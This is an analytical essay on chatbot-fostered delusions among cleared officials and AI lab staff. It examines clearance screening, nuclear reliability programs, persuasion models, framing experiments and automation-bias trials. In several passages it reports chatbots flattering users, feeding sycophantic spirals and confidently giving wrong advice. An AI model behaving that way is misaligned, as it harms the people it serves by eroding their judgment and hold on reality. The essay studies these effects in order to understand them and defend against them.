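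The government has begun replacing the form with the *Personnel Vetting Questionnaire* (2023). One version of its mental health section, for certain public-trust jobs (responsible positions that need no access to secrets), still asks whether the applicant has ever had one of the listed diagnoses, but asks about hospital stays only in the past five years. Questions about symptoms, such as believing that one is being followed or has a special power, appear only if the applicant answers "I don't know" to the question about diagnoses. An applicant who has never seen a psychiatrist will naturally answer no, and so never reach the questions most likely to reveal an undiagnosed delusion.

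Adjudicators evaluate the answers under *SEAD 4*, a 2017 directive from the Director of National Intelligence. Guideline I, one of its 13 guidelines, covers psychological conditions. Paranoid or bizarre behavior can raise a concern even without a diagnosis. A stay in a psychiatric hospital, refusal of prescribed treatment, or a professional's opinion that a condition may impair the person's judgment can also raise one. Applicants can answer the concern by showing, for example, that treatment controls the condition or that the episode was temporary. Adjudicators may not count counseling alone against an applicant.

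No condition automatically leads to refusal. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues explain in *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief* that adjudicators weigh everything they know about a person, good and bad, but must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security. The nearest thing to an automatic bar is that people whom a court or agency has declared mentally incompetent need a special waiver to get access to the most sensitive programs.

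These rules are broad enough to cover a chatbot-fostered delusion. An employee who told colleagues that a chatbot had revealed a plot against him would raise a concern under Guideline I. But someone would first have to hear about the belief, recognize it as a problem and report it.

### How often a psychological concern ends in refusal

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts more than 95 percent of federal background investigations. It made 7.7 million clearance decisions between 2012 and 2023, and about 142,000 of them involved a psychological concern. DCSA (2024) reports that 1,165 people lost or failed to get a clearance because of a psychological concern combined with another problem, and 178 because of a psychological concern alone.

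The 178 may include people who kept their clearances. DCSA's *Behavioral mental health treatment not an automatic disqualifier for security clearance* (2025) describes them as having received "a statement of reasons/letter of determination", and a statement of reasons only sets out the government's case, which the employee can still contest. Even counting all 178, the total is 1,343, which is less than 1 percent of the decisions that involved a psychological concern and about 1 in 5,700 of all decisions.

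DCSA publishes these figures to persuade cleared staff that seeing a therapist won't cost them their jobs. The policy makes sense, because people who feared for their clearances would hide their symptoms. But it also means that formal refusals remove hardly anyone. If applicants had resembled the general public, in which about 1 person in 250 has an ongoing psychotic illness, roughly 31,000 of the 7.7 million decisions would have concerned such a person. (The true comparison is looser, since one employee can account for several decisions.)

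Some people with psychotic illnesses do well with treatment and get clearances. Many more probably never apply, since schizophrenia often interrupts education and careers. Some agencies also require a psychological examination, and applicants who fail may withdraw before the agency formally refuses them. Ordinary hiring and people's own choices may therefore keep out more people with psychotic illnesses than the clearance rules do.

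### What happens after the clearance

Cleared staff used to undergo a new investigation every five to ten years. DCSA retired these reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. The government now uses continuous vetting instead, which automatically and repeatedly checks databases for signs of trouble. According to Walsh and colleagues, it covers terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and information specific to each agency.

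These categories do not include medical records or chatbot conversations. The system could still detect the consequences of a delusion. Daniel ended up deep in debt and Biesma spent 100,000 euros, either of which might have triggered a financial alert, but by then each had been acting on his beliefs for months. A person who grew steadily more certain of something false but kept their savings and job would probably trigger no alert.

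Enrollment is also incomplete. The Performance Accountability Council reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that 78 percent of federal employees, contractors and service members were in the system in mid-2026, and it expects full enrollment in September 2028. Walsh and colleagues, by contrast, write that everyone in these groups is now enrolled. Much of the gap seems to be in jobs without access to secrets. Only 54 percent of people in non-sensitive public-trust positions were in the system.

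Staff must also report serious changes in their own circumstances and worrying behavior in others. Under rules that DCSA (2026) announced in May, contractors with clearances fill in a new questionnaire every five years. If someone has a psychotic episode a year after completing the form and nobody reports it, the next form isn't due for another four years.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the new continuous vetting system works. Jamison (2026) reports in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that defense contractors have complained about the lack of data on alerts, and that DCSA is now collecting more information on how it handles and resolves them.

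### A delusion in a cleared employee

Loughran (2024), in *ISCR Case No. 23-00567*, a decision by a Defense Department administrative judge, shows how these safeguards worked in one case. It had nothing to do with chatbots, since the illness began before ChatGPT existed. The employee, whom the decision does not name, had held a clearance since about 2008. He had a master's degree, a family and an excellent work record. Events then ran as follows:

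1. **2019.** He told the government agency where he worked about odd events and said he might have been drugged.
2. **July 2020.** He reported more concerns, then resigned before the agency could investigate. He moved to a defense contractor the next month.
3. **August and September 2020.** Police took him from work to an emergency room. He believed that the KGB wanted to kill him and that his wife might be a Russian spy. A second hospital later admitted him against his will for about a week and diagnosed a brief psychotic disorder.
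4. **May 2021.** He disclosed the hospital stay on his security questionnaire, and added that foreign intelligence had drugged him.
5. **October 2021.** A coworker showed the company's security staff a text exchange in which he made similar claims. The company investigated and reported him to the Defense Department.
6. **October 2022.** A psychologist examined him for the department and found no condition that currently posed a significant risk, but rated the future risk as at least medium.
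7. **April 2024.** Loughran denied the clearance.

The denial came nearly three years after the questionnaire and about five years after his first reports. The process did work in the end, though by then he was by all accounts much better. But the warnings came from police, a coworker and the man himself, and he might well have kept his clearance if he had been less honest on the form and more guarded in his texts.

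His colleagues' testimony is perhaps the most worrying part. One witness said the allegations seemed to describe a different person, yet also said the employee brought him possible signs of espionage, such as surveillance, a "few times a month". This looked like diligence because people in that job are supposed to watch for foreign spies. Talk of a conscious model or an imminent superintelligence might go unnoticed at an AI lab for the same reason. Loughran also points out that people with delusional disorder commonly seem normal as long as nobody brings up the delusion.

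Foreign intelligence services do target insiders, which makes such beliefs even harder to assess. The employee's father swore in an affidavit that a woman with an unusual amount of information about his son had approached him several times. Loughran thought most of the employee's beliefs were far more likely to be delusions, but declined to treat his belief about his parents as one. Loughran also could not completely rule out that a foreign service had targeted the employee.

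Loughran also considered how certain the employee sounded. In 2021 the employee wrote that foreign intelligence had drugged him, and Loughran counted this against him. By February 2022 he was writing only that it was possible, and for that reason Loughran held that the second statement was not disqualifying behavior. An official who is 80 percent sure of a false accusation, and so falls short of Girgis's threshold for a delusion, could therefore also pass a judge's test by wording the accusation carefully.

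This is a single case, and published decisions include only people who were caught and then fought to keep their clearances, so we can't tell from them how many others went unnoticed.

### Removals from nuclear duty

The longest public record of screening followed by close monitoring comes from the military's Personnel Reliability Program, which certifies people who handle nuclear weapons. The program's current manual is the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), last changed in 2022. The program covered 12,000 airmen in 2012, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but the most detailed figures are from the Cold War.

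Candidates went through a background investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of their personnel files and an interview. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, found that the program nevertheless removed between 4 and 5 percent of its members in most years from 1975 to 1983, and about 3 percent a year in the late 1980s. About 66,000 removals took place between 1975 and 1990:

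| Reason for removal | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court-martial, serious convictions or contempt for the law | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or motivation | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

In 1990, psychiatric or behavioral problems accounted for 27 percent of the 1,900 removals. That is about 510 people, or 1 in 130 of everyone in the program that year. The category is broad, so few of them are likely to have been psychotic, but all had passed the initial screening, which left their problems for later monitoring to find.

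The removal figures don't support Abrams's conclusion that the nuclear forces contained at least 1,900 unstable people at any one time. The program removed 1,900 people over a whole year, many for reasons such as drug use or a poor attitude, which don't necessarily indicate instability. If each had been a problem for six months before removal, about 950 such people would have been serving at any one time. But the count leaves out everyone the program never caught.

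Some of those people are discovered only after a disaster. In January 1989 an 18-year-old Marine killed himself while on guard duty at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State. For weeks he had talked about suicide and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam, but nobody had reported it. A year later a missile technician from the same base killed three people and then himself. The Navy later found that he had been known to drink heavily and claim to be a trained assassin, but that his superiors had never heard about it. Both men were certified under the program. Abrams chose Bangor because of its cluster of violent incidents, so it can't be typical, but in both cases the warning signs never reached anyone with the power to act.

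Rowan (2015), in *A Perfect Record*, cites a guide by Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan that lists the belief that background checks are foolproof among the dangerous assumptions organizations make about insiders. Rowan also notes that nobody had ever launched a nuclear weapon without authorization. Screening alone can't explain that, given how many unsuitable people passed it.

### Why a clean record misses first episodes

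Screening out people with a history of psychosis prevents relapses but doesn't directly prevent first episodes, which made up 61 percent of the cases that the Vanderbilt researchers classed as "AI psychosis".

The armed forces reject recruits with a known history of psychosis, so military records offer a rough test of whether such screening also protects against first episodes. If it does, service members should fall ill much less often than civilians. Herrell and colleagues (2006) counted first hospital admissions in the US military between 1992 and 1996 and found a schizophrenia rate of about 16 per 100,000 people a year, compared with common civilian estimates of about 15.

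The comparison has weaknesses. Service members are mostly young men, who are at the highest risk of schizophrenia. The matching civilian rate would therefore be higher than 15, and screening may have helped somewhat. Military hospitals may also record cases that civilian ones miss, which would inflate the military rate. But if screening had removed nine-tenths of the risk, these factors would be unlikely to hide it.

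Older figures are less useful. Abrams reports 6,324 diagnoses of schizophrenia and 6,370 of other psychotic states in the Army during the 1980s. With roughly 780,000 active soldiers, that is about 160 per 100,000 a year, about six times the civilian rate for all psychotic disorders. The Army's doctors may have diagnosed psychosis more freely than civilian researchers did, or counted some patients more than once. The figures still rule out the idea that screened soldiers hardly ever become psychotic.

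A clean record becomes more informative with age. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder usually begin between the late teens and the early thirties, so a 45-year-old with no history has passed the years of highest risk. An employer can infer much less from the same record in a 23-year-old. Most senior officials are past those years, while AI labs and the lower ranks of the military employ many people who are still in them. Late first episodes still happen, and the cleared employee in Loughran's decision was hospitalized at about 42.

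Investigators can also look for risk factors, such as drug use, which have some predictive value. But even a perfect investigation would miss people whose oddities nobody considers a problem. *In Search Of AI Psychosis* describes a relative of Scott Alexander who ran a successful business, is happily married and has no signs of mental illness. He also has his own quantum theory of evolution, which he rarely mentions unless someone else brings it up. After years of apparent inactivity, he is working on it again with the help of chatbots. Alexander meets many such people when reviewing grant applications, including some who have decent jobs and plans for perpetual motion machines. Their employers would probably have only praise for them if an investigator asked.

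### Elected officials and AI lab staff

None of this applies to the people at the top of government. The US Constitution sets a few requirements for members of Congress, such as age, citizenship and residence, and the Supreme Court has ruled that neither Congress nor the states may add others. A law requiring new members to pass a psychological evaluation before taking their seats would almost certainly be unconstitutional. Members can also see classified information without the clearances their aides need. The Personnel Reliability Program covers the crews who would carry out a nuclear launch order but not the president who would give it.

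Voters and journalists examine political candidates, often more harshly than an investigator would. Most politicians also reach high office in middle age, after colleagues have watched them work for years. But nobody can compel them to release their medical records, and once in office they don't fill out a security questionnaire.

AI lab employees who work on classified government contracts need security clearances, but US law limits what a lab can ask the rest. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a company may not ask about an applicant's psychiatric history before offering a job, so a lab could not copy the government's questionnaire into its application form. After the offer, the company may require a medical examination only if it requires one of everyone starting in the same kind of job. Once people are at work, questions about their mental health must be job-related and justified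 by business necessity.

The leading labs do not appear to have published any psychological standard for their staff. They say more about controlling access. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it described measures such as requiring two people to authorize access to a model's weights. Such controls limit what a deluded employee can do, but they don't detect the delusion. Labs presumably check identity, past employment and criminal records, as other technology companies do, but these checks would have found nothing in Ms. A's case.

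According to Executive Gov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*, the US cybersecurity agency's 2026 guide discusses the use of AI to deceive or manipulate people inside an organization. The guide recommends working with at-risk individuals before they cause harm, which relies more on managers and colleagues than on screening during hiring.

A lab's hiring process still filters out some people. Several rounds of technical interviews will usually exclude people whose thinking is disorganized, and a demanding career will already have excluded others. The process is much less likely to catch a fixed delusion on one subject, for the reason Loughran gave.

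### Selecting for achievement

Hiring for talent might even select for people at higher risk of bipolar disorder. MacCabe and colleagues (2010) followed more than 700,000 people who finished compulsory school in Sweden at about 16, using national hospital records to identify later admissions for bipolar disorder. Students with excellent grades were nearly four times as likely to be admitted as students with average grades (hazard ratio 3.8, 95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.8). The link seemed confined to men.

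Mania in bipolar disorder often brings grandiose ideas, little need for sleep and great confidence, all of which appear in accounts of chatbot-fostered delusion. People with the disorder can function very well between episodes, and a first episode may come long after they have done well in a job interview.

The result is a weak basis for conclusions about AI labs, though. Only a few hundred people in the study were admitted with bipolar disorder, so the confidence interval is wide. The risk is very small to begin with and remains small when multiplied by four. The study followed people only to about age 31 and missed anyone whose illness never required a hospital stay. Students with the worst grades were also at higher risk than average ones, so risk does not simply rise with grades. School grades at 16 are also a poor proxy for whatever an AI lab selects for.

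Schizophrenia shows the opposite pattern. An earlier Swedish study by the same group found that students with poor grades had a much higher risk, though some of them may already have been in the early stages of the illness. An employer that hires only top students would therefore tend to get fewer people who will develop schizophrenia and perhaps more who will develop bipolar disorder. Nobody has shown whether the total number of psychotic episodes would go up or down.

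AI labs may also select for an interest in strange ideas, since until recently few people without that interest took superintelligence seriously. *In Search Of AI Psychosis* raises the possibility that a willingness to think about speculative and controversial ideas alone is itself a risk factor. That is only a guess, but a lab that screened out people with this trait would turn away many of its best researchers.

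### What the filters do to the odds

Alexander's survey allows a best-case estimate of what screening could achieve. Rejecting everyone with a known psychotic illness would have left 41 of his 60 classified cases. Also rejecting people with other known risk factors, such as PTSD or an obsession with conspiracy theories, would have left 22.

Take an organization with 5,000 staff and start from Alexander's loose rate of 1 case per 8,000 people a year. The chance of at least one case in a year is

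1 − (1 − 1/8,000)^5,000 ≈ 46 percent.

To include the effect of screening, multiply the rate by 41/60 or 22/60:

| Whom the employer turns away | Cases left | Yearly risk per person | Chance of a case in one year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 1 in 8,000 | 46% | 96% |
| People with a known psychotic illness | 41 | 1 in 11,700 | 35% | 88% |
| People with any known risk factor | 22 | 1 in 21,800 | 20% | 68% |

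Even under the strictest policy, the organization would more likely than not have a case within five years. Many of these cases would be mild. If we count only the six people who had no known risk factors and became fully psychotic, the chance of a case in one year falls to about 6 percent.

The 20 percent figure is probably too low, because the calculation excludes cases among people with risk factors but still counts those people in the population. An employer that rejects applicants with risk factors hires others in their place, who also carry some risk. If a quarter of the population has one of these risk factors, the 22 remaining cases come from only three-quarters of the people. Each person's risk is then a third higher than in the table, and the chance of a case in one year rises from 20 to 26 percent. The same correction hardly changes the 35 percent figure, because psychotic illness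 is rare.

Sampling error matters about as much. With only 60 cases, the true share without known risk factors could easily be between 26 and 49 percent, which would put the one-year chance between about 15 and 27 percent.

The calculation also assumes that staff would develop delusions at the same rate as the friends and relatives of Alexander's readers in 2025. Heavier chatbot use could raise the rate at an AI lab, and better-behaved models could lower it everywhere. The calculation also treats cases as independent. If a single bad product update affected many people at once, cases would cluster. For the same average number of cases, there would be more years with none and a few years with several.

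The assumption that screening finds everything is the most generous one. Alexander's categories depend on what a friend knew, which may include drug use or an obsession that appears in no record. The clearance rules also don't automatically exclude people with PTSD or people who spend their free time reading about conspiracies. If an employer turned away only half of the people in each of the two risk groups, 41 of the 60 cases would remain, and the chance of a case in one year would be back at 35 percent.

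## Whether expertise protects against a persuasive chatbot

When Anthony Tan published the story of his breakdown, readers argued over whether knowing more about AI would have protected him. One commenter on Reboot, a technology publication, wrote that if you know what a language model is and treat it like a toy, it is "pretty much impossible to go insane over it", and concluded that education about AI was the only remedy. Another replied that people can know everything about how AI works and still get addicted to it, just as smokers know what smoking does to them.

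Both were talking about knowledge of language models. Insiders may also have expertise in the subject under discussion, such as physics or Russian politics, and general reasoning ability (skill at weighing evidence on any subject). A person can have one of these without the others, and each helps in judging different claims.

A physicist can check what a chatbot claims about physics but may have no way to check its claim that a colleague is a spy. Knowing that a chatbot produces text by predicting the next word gives someone a reason to doubt its professions of love, but no way to check its proofs. The first commenter also believed that language models have very few real uses. That belief can hardly protect engineers at an AI lab whose own models solve famous problems in mathematics. Reasoning ability applies to every subject but depends on facts, and a person in a delusional spiral gets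 many of those facts from the chatbot.

### How knowledge can make people easier to persuade

In 1968 the psychologist William McGuire proposed that persuasion takes two steps. A person first has to take in the message and then has to accept it. The political scientist John Zaller built this idea into a 1992 book on public opinion, as part of what he called the Receive-Accept-Sample model. (The sampling step concerns how people answer surveys and doesn't matter here.) Looking back twenty years later, Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, gave up several of the book's claims but still defended the model at its core. The first two steps amount to a multiplication:

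P(persuaded) = P(receives the message) × P(accepts it, having received it)

According to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a course handout, people who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to come across messages about it and understand them. People also resist arguments that conflict with their existing leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. So knowledge can make people more likely to take in a message but less likely to accept it.

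The table shows how this might work, using invented numbers. The last two columns change one assumption each.

| Listener's knowledge | Receives the message | Accepts it, having received it | Persuaded | Persuaded if everyone has a 95% chance of receiving it | Persuaded if everyone who receives it has an 80% chance of accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 80% | 16% | 76% | 16% |
| Middle | 60% | 50% | 30% | 48% | 48% |
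| High | 90% | 10% | 9% | 10% | 72% |

In the basic version, people with a middle level of knowledge are the easiest to persuade, because they can follow the argument but often miss what is wrong with it. Going from low to middle knowledge triples the chance of receiving the message and cuts the chance of accepting it by less than half, so persuasion rises. From middle to high knowledge, the chance of receiving the message rises by only half and the chance of accepting it falls to a fifth, so persuasion falls.

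McGuire and Zaller were thinking of speeches, advertisements and news, which many people miss or misunderstand. A chatbot can explain an idea again in simpler words as often as the user asks. If that brings everyone's chance of receiving the message to 95 percent, then the less people know, the easier they are to persuade. This suggests that expertise may protect people more against a chatbot than against a newspaper.

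In the last column, by contrast, the best-informed people are the easiest to persuade. If a message suits everybody's existing leanings, nobody has a reason to resist it, and the best informed are the most likely to understand it. Zaller thinks something like this happens in politics. In a 2008 survey of American voters, the best informed held the opinions that matched party ideology most closely, even though they should be the most able to argue with their leaders. Among the best-informed quarter, 73 percent of those who did not favor higher taxes on the rich wanted to limit abortion, compared with 16 percent of those who did. The two issues have little to do with each other, so Zaller suspects that many of these people took both positions from their party. He grants that the survey can't prove this, since well-informed people with similar values might reach the same conclusions independently.

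We can't predict how expertise will affect persuasion without also knowing what the person already believes. An engineer at an AI lab who already suspects that language models have feelings would understand a sophisticated argument that a particular model is suffering, and might not want to resist it. A colleague who finds the idea ridiculous would use the same knowledge to rebut the argument.

People also don't always act on opinions they pick up from others. Zaller cites research by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, who found that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when they vote. An official might likewise adopt a chatbot's view and never act on it.

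### The same choice in different words

Experiments on framing test whether expertise protects people from irrelevant influences on their judgment. In a typical problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. Program A will save 200 of them. Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same programs in terms of deaths, and are told that 600 people will die under Program A. Each program saves 200 people on average under either wording, but most people choose the safe program when they read about lives saved and the risky one when they read about deaths.

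In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave such problems to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave a similar problem to 154 members of parliament and 1,557 ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians' results appear in the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*. The table shows how many people in each group chose the risky program.

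| Group | Wording about lives saved | Wording about deaths | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% | 40 points |
| Politicians | 41% | 80% | 39 points |
| Citizens | 36% | 71% | 35 points |

The wording affected philosophers and politicians about as much as their comparison groups. Its effect was slightly larger among the experts, but that could easily be due to chance.

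Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tried to remove the effect by telling half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and making them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took nearly twice as long, but the wording affected their answers just as much. Sixty-two percent of the philosophers said they already knew about framing effects, and 13 percent claimed expertise on them, but neither familiarity nor claimed expertise reduced the effect. This gives reason to doubt that reading about sycophancy will help engineers resist it.

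The order of the questions also affected participants' answers. Participants judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar: diverting it onto a track where it would kill one person, and pushing a person into its path. When the diversion came first, 24 percent rated the two acts as equally good or bad. When the push came first, 45 percent did. Philosophers were no less affected by the order than other academics. Philosophy professors specializing in ethics appeared to be more affected than other philosophers, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) had already reported similar order effects, and Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes later studies that confirmed them.

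The experts' answers could be defended as reasonable, because "200 people will be saved" might mean that at least 200 will be, which would make the safe program more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same wording should have had the same effect in the second problem each person read, where the answers were closer to an even split. The result surprised them, and they still suspect that a high enough level of expertise would help.

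Reyna and colleagues reported in 2014 that intelligence analysts were more prone to this framing effect than college students. An older meta-analysis found no significant difference between types of participant. Neither result suggests that a career spent evaluating evidence protects people from the effect.

None of these problems has a correct answer, though. Philosophers can't learn from their training whether to gamble with 800 lives, so their expertise could be of little help. But when a chatbot claims that a proof is valid or that a colleague has met a foreign spy, the claim is either true or false, and someone with the right knowledge may be able to check it.

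The second experiment on politicians came closer to a real decision. Participants decided whether a government that had invested $500 million in a loan program for small businesses, and lost some of it, should put in another $100 million. Eighty-four percent of 382 politicians said yes, compared with 71 percent of 4,415 citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency among politicians to throw good money after bad.

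That interpretation is open to doubt. In the scenario, the officials running the program projected that the new money would recover the entire loss and pay for itself, so anyone who believed them had a good reason to agree. Politicians also weren't more willing to continue after a bigger loss. Eighty-six percent agreed when the program had lost $50 million, and 81 percent when it had lost $200 million. Perhaps the politicians put more trust in the projection. If so, the result may be more relevant to chatbots than the researchers intended, since a chatbot can produce a confident projection in seconds.

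### Intelligence and the bias blind spot

Most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012 West, Meserve and Stanovich reported that people who did better on measures of thinking ability had a somewhat larger blind spot. According to a LessWrong post, *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*, West and colleagues said that more intelligent people tend to show most biases less than everyone else, or about as much, but are no better at recognizing that they might be biased. The post objects to coverage that took the study to mean clever people are more biased in general.

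Even the more modest finding has weak support. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) note in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* that a later study found no link between the blind spot and verbal test scores, and a small link in the opposite direction for math scores. Both studies relied on scores that participants reported from memory.

Mandel and colleagues also question whether the blind spot is a failure of self-knowledge. In their first experiment, 653 adults read descriptions of common biases and rated how much they and the average participant showed each one. On a seven-point scale, they gave themselves 4.20 and the average participant 4.73. But they had just read that people in general show these biases, and it was reasonable to treat this as stronger evidence about the average person than about themselves. Some people are also less biased than average and are right to think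 so.

Engineers who underestimate how easily a chatbot could sway them might be slower to ask for help, though not necessarily easier to persuade. The software engineer who became infatuated with a chatbot character called Charlotte had earlier assumed that nobody who understood the technology could have such silly ideas. Mandel and colleagues cite studies in which forensic scientists saw bias as a problem in their profession but saw much less of it in their own work. An AI lab whose staff think the same way about chatbots may need to offer help before anyone asks.

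### Physicians who received wrong advice

A trial with physicians tested much more directly whether experts accept false claims from a chatbot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, the doctors worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. They had their usual resources and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

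Half the doctors got ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning:

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
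| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Only half the cases contained errors. If the whole difference came from those cases, the wrong advice lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in each. About 70 percent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

These doctors had subject knowledge, some knowledge of language models and, presumably, good general reasoning ability, and they still did much worse with wrong advice. Because every group received training, we can't tell whether it prevented an even larger drop or did nothing. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT. The doctors who got unaltered advice may have done better than they would have alone, in which case part of the 14 points is help that the other doctors missed and only the rest is harm from the errors.

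Experts can also ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 American physicians access to a language model and limited the rest to conventional resources. Access made no significant difference to the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. But the model, working through the cases alone, scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 30).

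This fits what psychologists call algorithm aversion. Medical Economics reports that in about three-quarters of studies of it, people distrusted and overrode a computer's advice even after learning that it was more accurate than they were. Highly trained experts, including physicians, did so most.

Doctors in one trial followed bad advice, and doctors in another made little use of a model that could have helped them. Both findings can be right. The Pakistani doctors received finished recommendations, while the others needed some skill to get useful answers out of the model. Doctors may also judge a recommendation mainly by whether it sounds plausible, in which case they would reject correct but surprising diagnoses and accept convincingly written errors.

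### Distrust and discernment

There is still a good case that expertise protects people, because subject knowledge lets them check claims. Users of Lean saw through David Budden's Navier–Stokes files within hours by checking them this way. A non-mathematician who received the same files from a chatbot might have believed them for months.

Work that produces quick feedback should also teach people where a model fails. A programmer who accepts bad code from a chatbot often finds out the same afternoon, when the program crashes. This may be one reason Sharma and colleagues found so little potential for distorted beliefs in conversations about software. Someone who has seen a model call a function that doesn't exist is probably more careful with its claims about other things.

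But the lesson may not carry over to other subjects. Users get no clear sign, like a program crashing, when a chatbot is wrong about their marriage or its own consciousness. An engineer whose coding assistant is almost always right may even trust it more on those questions than someone who has never used it. As models improve, people who use them will probably see fewer errors and more evidence that they are reliable.

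Many of the delusions in the reported cases also lay outside the person's field. Ms. A could not use her medical training to judge whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself, nor could Daniel use his knowledge of software to judge claims about aliens. Nobody is an established expert on whether a particular chatbot is conscious. Because the user and chatbot choose the subject together, a conversation that begins in the user's field can easily move outside it.

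Distrusting chatbots in general also leads to mistakes. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 75 cases in 100 right and a model gets 90. A doctor who ignored the model entirely would avoid its errors but get 15 fewer cases right than by always following it. Staff at an AI lab could hardly do their jobs if they ignored models. They need to distrust the particular answers that are wrong, which is much harder to teach than general distrust.

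*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested a way to reduce automation bias. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. Each rating averaged the judgments of three language models from different families. The doctors shown this additional information scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

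Every doctor in the trial already had AI training, but that general training left room for improvement. The trial can't show which of the two aids helped, but a warning about a specific answer seems more useful than a reminder that chatbots make mistakes. The traffic light also gives users a second opinion, as the second chatbot did when it helped Allan Brooks out of his delusion. It would fail if all the models made the same error, for instance because their developers had trained them all to please users.

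Training in AI literacy is partly a warning that a chatbot may mislead you. In *Forewarned and forearmed*, Wood and Quinn (2003) analyzed earlier experiments in which people learned that someone was about to try to persuade them. A warning can strengthen resistance if it makes people want to protect their existing views, but it can also weaken it. People who expect a very persuasive message sometimes shift toward it in advance, since giving way early hurts their self-esteem less than losing the argument. Others soften their views to appear open-minded.

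The effect of a warning may therefore depend on how a lab words it. Telling staff that chatbots can flatter people out of sound opinions might make them want to protect their own, while telling them that the next model will be more persuasive than any human could encourage some of them to give in early. This is a guess about how the findings Wood and Quinn reviewed would apply to chatbots, since the experiments predate them.

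Related forms of training have had mixed results. In a 2025 review of media-literacy lessons, 43 percent of 678 measured effects were not statistically significant, although more sessions seemed to help. Psychologists have had more consistent success with "inoculation", in which people see weakened examples of a manipulative technique and learn how it works. The benefit begins to fade after two to four weeks unless people get reminders, so a single training day for new employees would probably do little good a year later. Tests of inoculation also mostly use short pieces of misinformation, which people can spot and dismiss. A chatbot conversation that drifts over several weeks may contain no single message that looks like the technique they learned about.

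In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users who knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic spiraled much less often, but they applied that knowledge perfectly at every turn. The philosophers who knew about framing effects apparently didn't apply their knowledge so consistently, and neither do people in experiments on repetition. In 2015 the psychologist Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that people rate a false statement as truer if they have seen it before, even when they know the correct answer. In a spiral, a chatbot spends much of the time repeating the same idea in new words.

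### From wrong answers to delusions

Most of these studies measured ordinary bias or error, which differs from delusion. A philosopher who chooses a gamble with 800 hypothetical lives because the question mentioned deaths has not come to believe anything false. The Pakistani doctors did accept false diagnoses, but a doctor normally drops a diagnosis when a test result contradicts it, whereas a person with a delusion explains contrary evidence away. The trial did not measure how sure the doctors were or how long their errors would have lasted.

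We therefore can't conclude that because expertise fails to prevent small errors, it also fails to prevent delusions. A delusional spiral takes many steps, and even slight protection at each step can add up. Suppose that a user must accept ten increasingly strange claims in a row to end up deluded. If a layperson has an 80 percent chance of accepting each claim, the chance of accepting all ten is

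0.8^10 ≈ 11 percent.

If an expert's chance of accepting each claim is 60 percent, the result is

0.6^10 ≈ 0.6 percent.

The expert is only a quarter less likely to accept any one claim but about eighteen times less likely to accept them all. An experiment that tested a single claim would therefore show a modest effect of expertise, while news reports of delusions would make experts look almost immune.

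The calculation assumes that the expert stays equally skeptical throughout, which is probably too optimistic because each accepted claim makes the next one seem less strange. If the expert's chance of accepting each claim rose to 95 percent after the first three, the chance of accepting all ten would be about 15 percent (0.6^3 × 0.95^7), higher than for a layperson who stayed at 80 percent. Expertise would then protect people mainly at the start of a conversation, and an expert who accepted the first few claims could be in as much danger as anyone else.

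Illness could have the same effect. As Ms. A's case suggests, a person who is short of sleep or becoming manic may be unable to apply what they know. Studies of rested professionals answering questions for an hour can't show how much of their expertise they could still use in that condition. But if illness is the main cause of the delusions, the chatbot's persuasion matters less, and so does who can resist it.

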